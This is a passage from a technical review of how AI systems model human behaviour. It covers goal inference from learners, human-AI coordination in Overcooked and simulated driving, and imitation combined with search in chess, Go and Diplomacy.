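The four stages are guaranteed to give an optimal pair of policies for the whole game if two conditions hold. Every goal must have best actions that aren't best for any other goal, and signalling must not reduce the reward, so that the person and robot get as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. An algorithm can check both conditions about as quickly as it could plan with the goal known.

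The guarantee also assumes perfectly rational players. Suppose the person has β = 5. With the values in the table, a block at the side raises the probability of shape 1 from 25% to 86%. If the imagined literal robot is much more consistent, with β = 10, the two actions become almost equally good for someone who wants shape 2, so the same block raises the probability only to 29%.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only by computation, with no human participants. They answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model is accurate. In the block game, a person can get either shape from the pragmatic robot, but only if they know the convention. The game has the same structure as the walk over grass, so a literal person would get the wrong shape 37.5% of the time from the pragmatic robot and 25% from the literal one. People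 might learn the convention after a few failures, which would favour the pragmatic robot, but the study did not test this.

### People who are still finding out what they like

A teacher knows the goal and chooses how to show it. Other people are still learning what they want, so their early choices may be poor evidence of it.

Suppose a person's usual café is worth 0.5 per visit. A new one is worth 1 when the coffee is good and 0 when it is bad. The person tries the new café first, then always goes to the café with the higher average so far. The first coffee is bad, so they never return, and an assistant sees one visit to the new café followed by nine to the old one. The assistant initially assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that the new café serves good coffee 70% of the time or that it does so 30% of the time.

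If the assistant assumes that people know their favourite and choose it 90% of the time, it puts the odds at 43 million to 1 that the person prefers the old café. If it models the person as still learning which café is better, only the first coffee counts as evidence, because the later visits follow from it. A bad coffee has a probability of 0.7 at the worse café and 0.3 at the better one, so the assistant is only 70% sure that the old café is better.

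In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) measured this mistake with simulated learners. In each of 50 rounds, a learner chose one of four options, each of which gave a reward of 0 or 1 with unknown probability. The robot saw the learner's choices but not the rewards, and could override any choice. For three of the five kinds of learner, a robot that assumed the learner already knew the best option had a worse estimate of the rewards after five choices than before it saw any. The next table shows how much trained robots changed the total reward over the 50 rounds.

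| How the simulated person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Samples from beliefs about each option | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Explores near-optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The person who switches after every loss learns poorly alone but is easy to help, because the robot can infer the previous payoff from each choice. Modelling the wrong kind of learning can also do harm. The first learner in the table lost 2.18 points when paired with a robot trained for the third.

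In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer who can't intervene could infer about a learner's preferences. They consider two assumptions about the learner. A *no-regret* learner's average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses noisily according to its reward estimates, which approach the true rewards.

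An observer watching a no-regret learner can find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from these guesses is at most 1 more than the learner's own. But the observer can't generally learn how good the other actions are. Someone who always picks the same film may like all films equally or hate every other one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a small error in estimating these rewards, however long the observer watches.

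A Boltzmann learner reveals more because they sometimes pick the inferior options. The observer counts how often they choose each action and infers the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Suppose a viewer picks thrillers half the time for 50 films while finding out what they like, and 80% of the time afterwards. With β = 1, the true reward for a thriller is 1.39 higher than for the alternative. The observer infers a gap of 0.62 after 100 films and 1.30 after 1,000. The early choices make the preference look weaker than it is, and this error shrinks slowly as the viewer makes more choices.

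The proof applies only when β is known and the learner's estimates converge. The café customer's estimates never converge, so watching for longer would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. The work is also purely theoretical, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave random rewards like the café's to future research.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) aims only to recover what the learner currently believes about the rewards. Without further information, an observer can learn nothing else about the rewards from the learner's choices. The observer could tell that the customer thinks the new café is worse, but not whether it really is worse. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) instead uses changes in behaviour, such as those of a driver practising on a new circuit. It looks for the reward that best explains each change, assuming the learner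 improves step by step.

### What the recordings would need

A model learned by imitation can capture teaching only if the recorded people were teaching. People who work alone have nobody to teach, so a model cloned from their behaviour will be close to literal. The recordings must show people working with an assistant that doesn't know their goal. They must also include the assistant's earlier actions, which people use to judge what it has understood. The model also needs enough data from each person to tell teachers from non-teachers. Such recordings can go out of date because people may teach a new assistant differently. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded Minecraft players with and without a human assistant, which partly meets these requirements.

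For learners, the recordings have to follow the same people from their first attempts and keep events in order. The model's input must include past choices and their results. If beginners make a certain mistake 50% of the time and experienced people make it 10% of the time, a model trained on equal numbers of both without that history will predict a 30% chance of the mistake for everyone.

Some of those results are hard to record. A game can log a score, but only the café customer knows how the coffee tasted, so researchers would have to ask after each visit. Labelling the goal is even harder, because researchers can't assign someone a taste in coffee. They would have to wait until the person's preferences settled and then use those preferences to label the earlier choices, but some people, like this customer, settle on the wrong café.

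## Working with a partner in Overcooked and in simulated driving

Sometimes an AI assistant is given the goal and doesn't have to infer it. In the video game *Overcooked*, for example, two cooks share a kitchen and both try to serve as many dishes as they can. An AI cook still has to predict what its partner will do next, which is the second use of a human model.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game to test how much that prediction matters. The players put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 steps, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns 20 points. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stay still or interact with whatever is in front of them. The five kitchens make cooperation difficult in different ways:

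| Kitchen | What the players have to do |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoid colliding in a small shared space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Divide the work so that each does the jobs they are better placed for |
| Coordination Ring | Agree on whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | Pass things to each other, because neither can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Notice that passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them around it |

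### Opponents' mistakes and partners' mistakes

Programs have learned to beat experts at competitive games through *self-play*, training only with copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argue that this works because an opponent's mistakes can only help the program. In one of their examples, a program would get 3 points against a perfect opponent but gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the program aims for an outcome worth 8 but gets 1 because its partner doesn't make the matching move.

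Suppose the program in the cooperative version also has a safe option worth 5. Aiming for 8 is then worthwhile only if the partner makes the matching move more than four times in seven. A program trained by self-play has only played with partners that always make that move.

### Training with a cloned partner

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online. After removing unfinished and very poor games, they had 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split each kitchen's games in half and fitted a behaviour-cloned model to each half. The first clone was a training partner for agents. The second, the test clone, stood in for a person in simulated trials.

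Both clones took as input a short list of hand-designed features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, because there were few recordings to learn from. They sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other over and over, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position. Most of the clones, when paired with copies of themselves, scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens but well below that in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

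The team then compared six agents:

- a self-play agent, which learned by reinforcement learning with a copy of itself
- a population-trained agent, from a group of three that trained with one another while altered copies of the best replaced the worst
- a joint planner, which computes the best plan for both players, takes the first step, sees what its partner did and plans again
- the training clone itself
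- a clone-trained agent, which used reinforcement learning to find a best response to the training clone
- a planner that computed its best response to the training clone

In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to play well, because the clone scored the points without them. Carroll and colleagues got better results by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the clone.

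The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but did much worse with the test clone and struggled even to match the training clone's own score. The clone-trained agent did better than both. Carroll and colleagues trained a reference agent directly with the test clone to show how well an agent could do with an exact model of its partner. The clone-trained agent scored lower than this reference agent because the two clones differ.

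In the only two kitchens where planning was feasible, the joint planner outscored the self-play agent when each played with a copy of itself. Its score dropped sharply with the test clone, apparently in large part because it was planning for a partner that moved optimally, and the clone moved much more slowly. A planner with an exact model of the test clone did well. But the training clone, which was fitted to similar people, was not a good enough model for a planner that relied on every predicted move. The planner that used it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. Carroll and colleagues had removed all randomness from the clones to make planning manageable, so once the planner and its partner returned to an earlier situation, they repeated the same moves.

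### How an agent ends up blocking its partner

Coordination Ring shows how a wrong expectation can stop both players. They have to travel between opposite corners of a loop, and either direction works as long as both use the same one. Self-play agents usually settled on one direction for each part of the task. Suppose that direction is clockwise:

1. During training, both copies walk clockwise, so the agent never has to deal with a partner coming the other way.
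2. A person who has no fixed preference sets off anticlockwise and meets the agent head-on.
3. The agent's policy is a best response to a partner who would be walking clockwise too. For that partner, stepping forward is the right move, so the agent steps forward and collides with the person.
4. Nothing has changed, so the agent tries to step forward again. The collisions continue until the person gives way.

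The clone-trained agent behaved more flexibly. It kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to collect a soup, even if a person was in the way, but tended to follow whichever direction the person had chosen when carrying onions.

In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the agent can coordinate badly with its partner even when they don't collide. Suppose one pot holds a finished soup and another still needs an onion. The person is close to the dishes and the finished soup, but the layout makes them better placed to fetch onions, so the quickest plan is for the person to fill the second pot while the agent serves the soup. Instead, the person seems about to pick up a dish. An agent that expects optimal play assumes they will turn around for an onion, so it keeps heading for its own dishes. Both players end up fetching a dish for the same soup, and neither fills the other pot.

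Carroll and colleagues present their explanations of the agents' behaviour as speculation based on watching games, but their measurements are consistent with those explanations. They tested how well each agent's policy predicted what people did when playing with an AI. The clones predicted people's actions reasonably well, but the self-play and population-trained agents predicted them poorly, often assigning almost no probability to the action a person took.

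### The study with people

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one of three agents. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play and population-trained agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person and the clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

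The advantage over self-play is uncertain. The team removed 41 games before this analysis because some players did nothing or left early, and many others deliberately got in the agent's way to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over population training remained significant.

The differences were also smaller with people than with the test clone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying a soup always moved right and then down, even if someone was standing in the top right corner. People could learn to stay out of that corner, but the test clone couldn't. The training clone didn't adapt either, so the agent trained with it couldn't learn to use a partner's ability to adapt.

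### Varied partners instead of recordings

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with one exposes an agent to more situations. That variety may have helped, rather than the clone's resemblance to a person. They thought this explanation was unlikely, partly because population training is also supposed to provide variety and didn't help, although their population had only three agents.

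Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested this alternative with a far more varied set of partners. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting values. Because the agents trained separately, they could settle on different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. The team saved a copy of each agent before training, when it earned about half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave 96 partners with a wide range of skill. They then trained a new agent as a best response to the whole pool. The partners in the pool no longer changed, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

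In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with partners trained in several different ways. They earned a bonus of $0.10 per soup, which averaged $6.74 per person, or about 3.4 soups per game across all partners. Teams with the pool-trained agent served significantly more soups than teams with a clone-trained, population-trained or self-play agent (p < 0.001 for each). The clone-trained agent beat self-play, as Carroll and colleagues had also found, but it did not significantly outperform a population of 32 agents that had trained together.

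People also preferred the pool-trained agent to every other kind, though only narrowly to the clone-trained one (p = 0.047). They preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one even though the two served similar numbers of soups, so scores alone don't explain their preferences. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) later used the same five kitchens to study people's preferences about AI partners.

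The table shows which kind of variety mattered in simulated games. It gives the average number of soups served when agents from different training pools played with three kinds of new partner.

| Training pool | Clone of human play | Self-play agents of varied skill | Untrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 agents, saved at three stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 32 agents, fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
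| 32 agents of varied design, fully trained only | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the less skilled partners from the pool cut the agent's score with the clone by more than half. Reducing the pool from 32 partners to 4, while keeping all three stages of training, only lowered the score from 10.6 to 8.4. Varying the partners' skill was therefore more useful than including many different conventions. People in the study stood still most of the time, which a fully trained partner seldom does, but the pool had prepared the agent for partners like that.

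This is the strongest evidence that an agent can cooperate with people without learning from recordings of them. It doesn't show that recordings are useless, because the agents' training partners differed in both kind and number. One agent trained with 96 artificial partners, and the other with a single clone. Strouse and colleagues also recorded only five games per kitchen, fewer than Carroll and colleagues had. A pool of varied clones would be a fairer test of human data, and Strouse and colleagues cite earlier work in which training with several clones made an agent more robust when paired with other programs. They suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

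The pool also depends on a known goal. Every partner in it learned to serve soup, so the pool can't be used to estimate how likely a person's action would be under some other goal. An assistant needs that estimate for the first job of a human model. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents aren't designed to infer people's preferences. They add that a method without human data may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach the task.

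### Predicting habits with a planner

A planner that can learn a person's habits during the game is a middle option between cloning and self-play. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) start from Boltzmann rationality's failure to account for habits. If someone took a longer route to work four days in a row, the model would still predict the shorter route on the fifth.

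Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that a person chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule for how to act in every situation, and then follows it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

J(π) is the expected total discounted reward of policy π. People are more likely to follow a policy with a higher J(π), but they can consistently follow a worse one. Each action a person takes is evidence about which policy they are following.

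For example, suppose 80% of people who walk to an office usually take route B, which is shorter, and 20% usually take route A. Everyone takes their usual route 90% of the time. Before it has data on a particular person, the model gives route A a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If that person then takes route A four days in a row, the odds that it is their usual route are about 1,640 to 1, so the model gives route A a probability of 0.90 on day five. A model that treats each day separately still gives it a probability of 0.26.

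The same change would affect goal inference. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether a person is going to the office or to a bakery, but knows that they go to the same place every day. Of people going to the bakery, 80% usually take route A. Four walks along route A favour the bakery by 66 to 1 if the assistant treats them as independent, but by only 4 to 1 if it allows for habits. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that their model would improve reward inference, but leave this to future work.

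Overcooked has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. Training favours policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. They then sample 50,000 policies, play out a game with each one and, still without using any recordings of people, train a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player has done so far.

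They tested the predictions on the recorded games from Carroll and colleagues, in three of the kitchens. The self-play and Boltzmann-rational models predicted people's actions no better than chance. The new model had seen only the earlier part of the three-minute game it was predicting, but it did nearly as well as a behaviour clone trained on other people's recordings from that kitchen.

Some of this success was easy because people stood still in most of the recorded steps. A version of the policy model that ignored the reward and started from random policies achieved a cross-entropy similar to the clone's, largely by predicting that people would stand still. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore repeated the test without those steps. The policy model and the clone still predicted people's actions better than Boltzmann rationality, while the version without a reward did poorly. The policy model predicted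 the right action slightly less often than the clone.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained agents to cooperate with each model, then paired the agents with a cloned stand-in for a person. The agent trained with the policy model consistently beat the one trained with the Boltzmann model and came close to the one trained with the clone. Giving it a memory of its partner's actions made little difference, which is surprising for a method designed to learn from those actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train. No people played with these agents, so the study's evidence from people covers how well the models predict behaviour, not how well the agents cooperate.

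### Starting a clone from good play

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, combine the same two components in the opposite order. A cloned neural network normally starts with random settings, so before it sees any data it predicts nearly random behaviour. Yang and colleagues start it with the settings of a self-play agent that already plays well, then train it on recordings of people. Because the network can already make soup, it only has to learn from the recordings how people differ from good players.

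The test was much harder than copying people in one kitchen. The self-play agent trained on kitchens drawn from about 10 trillion possible layouts, and the clones were tested in five kitchens that did not appear in their recordings. The clones received the full state of the game because it would be hard to design a short list of features that suited every layout. A simulated person, with some parameters fitted to real people's games, played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and half of those games were used for training.

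The ordinary clone served no soups in any of the five new kitchens, while the clone that started from good play did serve soups and scored much closer to the simulated person. Yet the two had almost the same cross-entropy, because people wait about 55% of the time and the ordinary clone had learned to predict waiting even more often.

A model of a person playing Overcooked can improve its prediction score without learning anything about onions, pots or the other player. Suppose the person waits 55% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other five actions. A model that uses only these percentages has a cross-entropy of 1.41, which is better than the 1.79 it would get by treating all six actions as equally likely.

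Yang and colleagues trained an agent as a best response to each model and paired it with the simulated person. The agents trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all the kitchens, though sometimes only slightly. The agent trained with the ordinary clone did worse than plain self-play, the reverse of what Carroll and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to clone quality, since Carroll and colleagues had used hand-designed features and a separate clone for every kitchen. If the available recordings can't produce a competent clone, assuming that people play optimally may be the better choice.

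All the evidence for the method comes from simulated people, whose main weakness was slowness. A clone that starts from good play can easily imitate someone who plays well but slowly. If people followed a different strategy from the self-play agent, the clone would have to learn more from the recordings.

### When the right situation never appears in the data

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), a driving study from the same year as the first Overcooked experiments, compared planned and learned human models more directly. It put a robot car in the middle lane of a simulated three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. A simulated human drove behind it in the middle or left lane. The robot's best move was to merge left in front of the human, who would slow down to make room. To choose that move, the robot had to predict how the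 human would respond.

The planning-based model assumed that the driver wanted to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions, and used IRL to learn how much each mattered. It also assumed that the driver knew the robot's plan. The learned model was a neural network that predicted the driver's actions from recent movements and the robot's plan. Both models started with recordings of the human driving alone.

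With the planning-based model, the robot merged in front of the human even before the model had any data on the two cars interacting. The model assumed that the human driver wanted to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down. The neural network had no examples of people reacting to another car, so it predicted almost no reaction, and the robot waited for the human to pass.

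More data didn't solve the problem. Swamy and colleagues first added recordings in which the robot drove near the human at a constant speed, but these contained only mild reactions. They then let the robot collect its own data. Its model predicted that the human wouldn't make room, so the robot didn't merge in front and never recorded a human making room. The neural network matched the planning-based model only after the team gave it examples of the best possible driving, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. Producing those examples required knowing the simulated human's true behaviour in advance.

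In Overcooked, the cloned models learned from recordings of two people responding to each other. The planning-based driving model could work without such examples because its designers had built in the driver's wish to avoid collisions. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have failed in the same way as the network if neither its starting point nor its data had included any influence between cars.

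### A wrong prediction that helped

In the first driving experiment, the simulated human fitted the planning-based model's assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues then changed the human in eight ways. For example, one version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and another stopped abruptly when a car came too close behind. The planning-based model still did better than the neural network when data were scarce. With more data, the neural network caught up in most cases but never did better. When they trained both models on the original driver and tested them on the changed ones, the planning-based model usually did better.

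But this success wasn't always due to good predictions. The clearest case was an aggressive driver who tried to stay in front of the robot. The planning-based model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot merged in front. Merging was a bad choice over the short distance the robot planned ahead, but over the whole drive, getting in front early earned more reward than waiting. The model's mistake therefore made up for the planner's limited range. More data improved the neural network's predictions but not its reward.

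Swamy and colleagues warn that in another environment the same kind of mistake could make a short-sighted planner worse. They expect learned models to perform best eventually on most tasks, given enough of the right data. In an earlier version of the study, the robot approached from behind and tried to get the human to move out of its lane. Most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan, so the task was little use for telling a good human model from a bad one.

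All the drivers were simulated, and the aggressive merge counted as a success only under a reward function the researchers wrote. A real driver who refuses to slow down might make the same merge dangerous. A designer who compares the two models by total reward would still choose the model that wrongly expects this driver to give way.

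## Combining imitation with search in chess, Go and Diplomacy

In the driving experiments, a high reward could hide a bad prediction. In board games, researchers can measure the two separately by counting how often a model predicts a person's next move and how often it wins. Records of human games are also plentiful. The chess site Lichess publishes its players' games, and Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained a program to play the strategy game Diplomacy using more than 150,000 human games. In chess, Elo ratings put all players' strength on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points against them.

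Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used records of human games to combine imitation with search, because each has a weakness on its own. Programs that only imitate tend to play worse than the people they copy. Maia is a family of chess programs trained purely by imitation, and its version for players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them. This is probably because strong players calculate several moves ahead, while a network trained by imitation goes straight from the position to a move. The weakest Maia models are an exception. They beat the players they copy when they stick to the moves they rate most likely, because averaging over many people removes each person's unusual mistakes.

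Programs that search for the best move without human examples are strong, but they often play moves that people don't. Three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program, matched human moves 35% to 43% of the time, compared with 58% for an imitation model.

### The piKL formula

piKL looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that the imitation model gives to move a, Q(a) is the value that search gives to the move, and λ is the price of departing from human play. The best policy follows in four steps:

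1. Write out the KL divergence, so that each move contributes π(a) × Q(a) − λ × π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)).
2. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't raise the total. The derivative, Q(a) − λ × log(π(a) / τ(a)) − λ, must therefore be the same for every move.
3. It follows that log(π(a) / τ(a)) equals Q(a) / λ plus a constant that all moves share.
4. Take exponentials and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

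π(a) = τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ) / Σ τ(a′) × exp(Q(a′) / λ)

Suppose people choose a move worth 0 in 80% of cases and a move worth 1 in the other 20%. piKL gives the better move a probability of 0.23 at λ = 5, 0.40 at λ = 1 and 0.97 at λ = 0.2. At λ = 1, copying people exactly scores 0.20 on the objective. Always playing the better move has an expected value of 1 but a penalty of 1.61 for departing from human play, so it scores −0.61. The piKL policy has an expected value of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.11, so it scores about 0.30.

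If τ gives every move the same probability, the formula becomes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/λ. Boltzmann rationality assumes that two equally bad moves are equally likely, whereas piKL can learn from the recordings that people often make one of them and almost never the other. If a move is missing from the recordings and τ gives it zero probability, piKL also gives it zero probability, however good the move is.

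### How tree search approximates it

Chess and Go programs commonly use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up its estimates of Q through repeated passes:

1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1). N is the number of passes so far through this position, n(a) is the number that tried move a, and c is a constant.
2. Repeat this at each later position until the search reaches one it has not seen before.
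3. Ask a neural network how likely each side is to win from there, and use the answer to update Q for every move on the path.
4. After the last pass, play each move with a probability equal to its share of the passes.

Early on, the search mostly tries moves that people tend to play. As a move gets more passes, its bonus shrinks and its estimated value matters more. Jacob and colleagues draw on an earlier proof that the resulting policy approximately maximises expected value minus a penalty for departing from τ. With the 50 passes they used, the penalty's weight λ is about c/7.

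The penalty in tree search is KL(τ ‖ π) rather than KL(π ‖ τ), so the formula is slightly different. In the two-move example, the better move would get probabilities of 0.24, 0.45 and 0.85 at the same three values of λ. Jacob and colleagues didn't find the exact form of the penalty critical for their purposes.

### Small gains in prediction, large gains in strength

They added search to three Maia models and to an imitation model of professional Go players. The table gives the results at the value of c that gave the best predictions. The last column shows how the version with search scored against the same model without it, counting a draw as half a win.

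| People whose moves the model predicts | Accuracy, imitation only | Accuracy with search | Score against imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess players rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | not tested |
| Chess players rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | not tested |
| Chess players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 88% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 88% |

An earlier chess study had found that search made predictions of human moves worse, but it used the settings of a standard engine, which give human habits less weight. Jacob and colleagues saw the same effect when they reduced that weight by lowering c to 0.5. The search model's score against the imitation model rose to 94% in chess and 96% in Go, but it predicted human moves less accurately than imitation alone.

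Search helped more for stronger players and in slower games. For players rated about 1900, it added 0.8 points of accuracy in three-minute games and about 2.2 in the slowest games, though the second figure is less certain. This fits the idea that search captures people's planning, since people plan more when they have more time.

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) points out that accuracy misses the natural variability of human choices, but cross-entropy improved too, from 1.440 to 1.418 for the 1900-rated chess players and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go. None of these programs played against people, so the claim that the version with search would match the strength of a 1900-rated player is an inference from its results against Maia.

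Jacob and colleagues also tried the method in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Partners share a score of up to 25, and three wrong plays reduce it to zero. The recorded human games averaged 15.9 points. Two copies of an imitation model averaged 8.8 when they sampled their moves. Adding search at λ = 10 raised the average to 15.2, with little change in how well they predicted human moves. But much of the imitation model's weakness came from sampling, since two copies that always played their most likely move averaged 19.7 without any search.

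### Search when seven people move at once

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them together. An army can support another player's attack, so players need each other's help, but in the *no-press* version they can't talk and must signal their intentions through their moves. A player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

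Ordinary tree search doesn't work in Diplomacy because the value of an order depends on the orders other players give at the same time, so Jacob and colleagues wrote a new algorithm. It takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation model, then runs 512 rounds. In each round, every simulated player samples an action, and each then updates their policy with a version of the piKL formula, where Q is an action's average payoff against the others' samples so far. The final policy is the average over all rounds.

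One piKL program then played against six copies of the imitation model:

| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0 (search with no penalty) | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, an action that raises the expected score by ten percentage points becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as it was under the imitation model. This version played better than the imitation model and predicted human orders as accurately. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve on the accuracy of imitation.

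At λ = 0.001, the program scored higher than search with no penalty and predicted human play better. Staying close to human play probably helped because the program predicted human-like orders from the other players. But the opponents in this test were copies of the model that supplied τ, so those predictions were unusually accurate. In a mixed pool of eight programs, it only slightly outscored the best search without a penalty, 32.9% to 31.3%.

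### Reinforcement learning that stays close to human play

These programs searched only one turn ahead and relied on a network trained on human games to predict what would happen afterwards. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained better networks through self-play. During training, every copy of the program chose its orders with piKL, with τ fixed at the original imitation model, to keep the copies from settling on conventions of their own, as the Overcooked agents had.

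Starting from human play wasn't enough to keep an agent's predictions of human orders accurate. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent that started as a copy of the imitation model, with no penalty for departing from it, its predictions got worse as training went on. The agent with the penalty became a much stronger player, and its predictions stayed accurate.

They also replaced the single λ with one that each simulated player draws at random from a list in each round of the calculation, so some players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue their score. The agent uses this mixture to predict everyone's orders, but uses a low λ to choose its own. It therefore separates its model of people from its response to them, as an assistant has to do.

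Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games against four agents. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The two agents trained with piKL, both called Diplodocus, differed in how close they stayed to human play.

| Agent | Training | Average score (± standard error) | Elo rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
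| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, close to human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, with a looser tie to human play | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the imitation model | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The gap between DORA and the rest is clear, but the others are too close to rank. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the results don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best human players or, on their own, better than BRBot. About 80 of the games ended earlier than planned because of a contractor's mistake. The evidence that Diplodocus is better than BRBot is stronger in games between programs, where the Diplodocus agents averaged 28% and 29% and BRBot averaged 18%. Three experts judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and each also picked one as the agent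 they would most like to cooperate with.

BRBot, like the clone-trained agents in Overcooked, learned a best response to an imitation model. Bakhtin and colleagues think it did worse because it learned to exploit the model's blunders, which real people make less often. Adding some planning to the human model removes many of those blunders. An assistant trained with an imitation model of a person could have the same problem if it learned to correct mistakes that its user would never make.

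### Newer models of chess players

Better imitation has since raised accuracy by more than search did in 2021. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves without search, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models on the same 884,049 positions. The previous best program, Allie, reached 55.7% by imitation alone and 55.9% with search. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Jacob and colleagues, who used different games.

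Search still helped Allie match the strength of its opponents. Allie predicts how long a person would think about a position and searches longer when the predicted time is longer. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports an average gap of only 49 Elo points between Allie and its opponents in online games against people rated 1000 to 2600. Versions with no search or a fixed amount of it were substantially worse at matching their opponents' strength. The 2021 chess work did not include a test against people.

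Search seems to improve move prediction most for the strongest players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 most likely moves from Maia-3, had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate each one, and trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Cross-entropy fell by 0.5% for players rated 2500 to 2600, 4.3% for those rated 2800 to 2900, and 21.9% for those rated above 3000.

Part of that last figure arises because Maia-3 models such highly rated players poorly. In a smaller experiment that changed only whether the network received Stockfish's evaluations, adding them reduced cross-entropy by 9.6% for players rated above 3000. The evaluations helped most when the move Maia-3 considered most likely was a tactical mistake that the player avoided. Some players might have secretly used an engine, which would produce the same pattern, although Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had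 flagged. Results from Go partly address this concern, since search improved predictions of professionals by about 2% both in 2014–15, before they could study with strong programs, and in 2025, but made almost no difference for amateurs.

When a game is new, there are no records of human play to imitate. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compared two planning models on games that the players had not seen before. An "Intuitive Gamer" model generally predicted their moves better than an "Expert Gamer" model with deeper search, so more search doesn't give a better model of people who don't yet know how to play well.

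### What a known goal leaves untested

All these programs have the players' goal built in. Q measures a player's chance of winning or expected score, and τ comes from people who were nearly all trying to maximise it. But a parent may play badly on purpose to let a child win, and a chess model with this fixed goal treats the parent's moves as mistakes. Such games are too rare to lower the model's average accuracy much.

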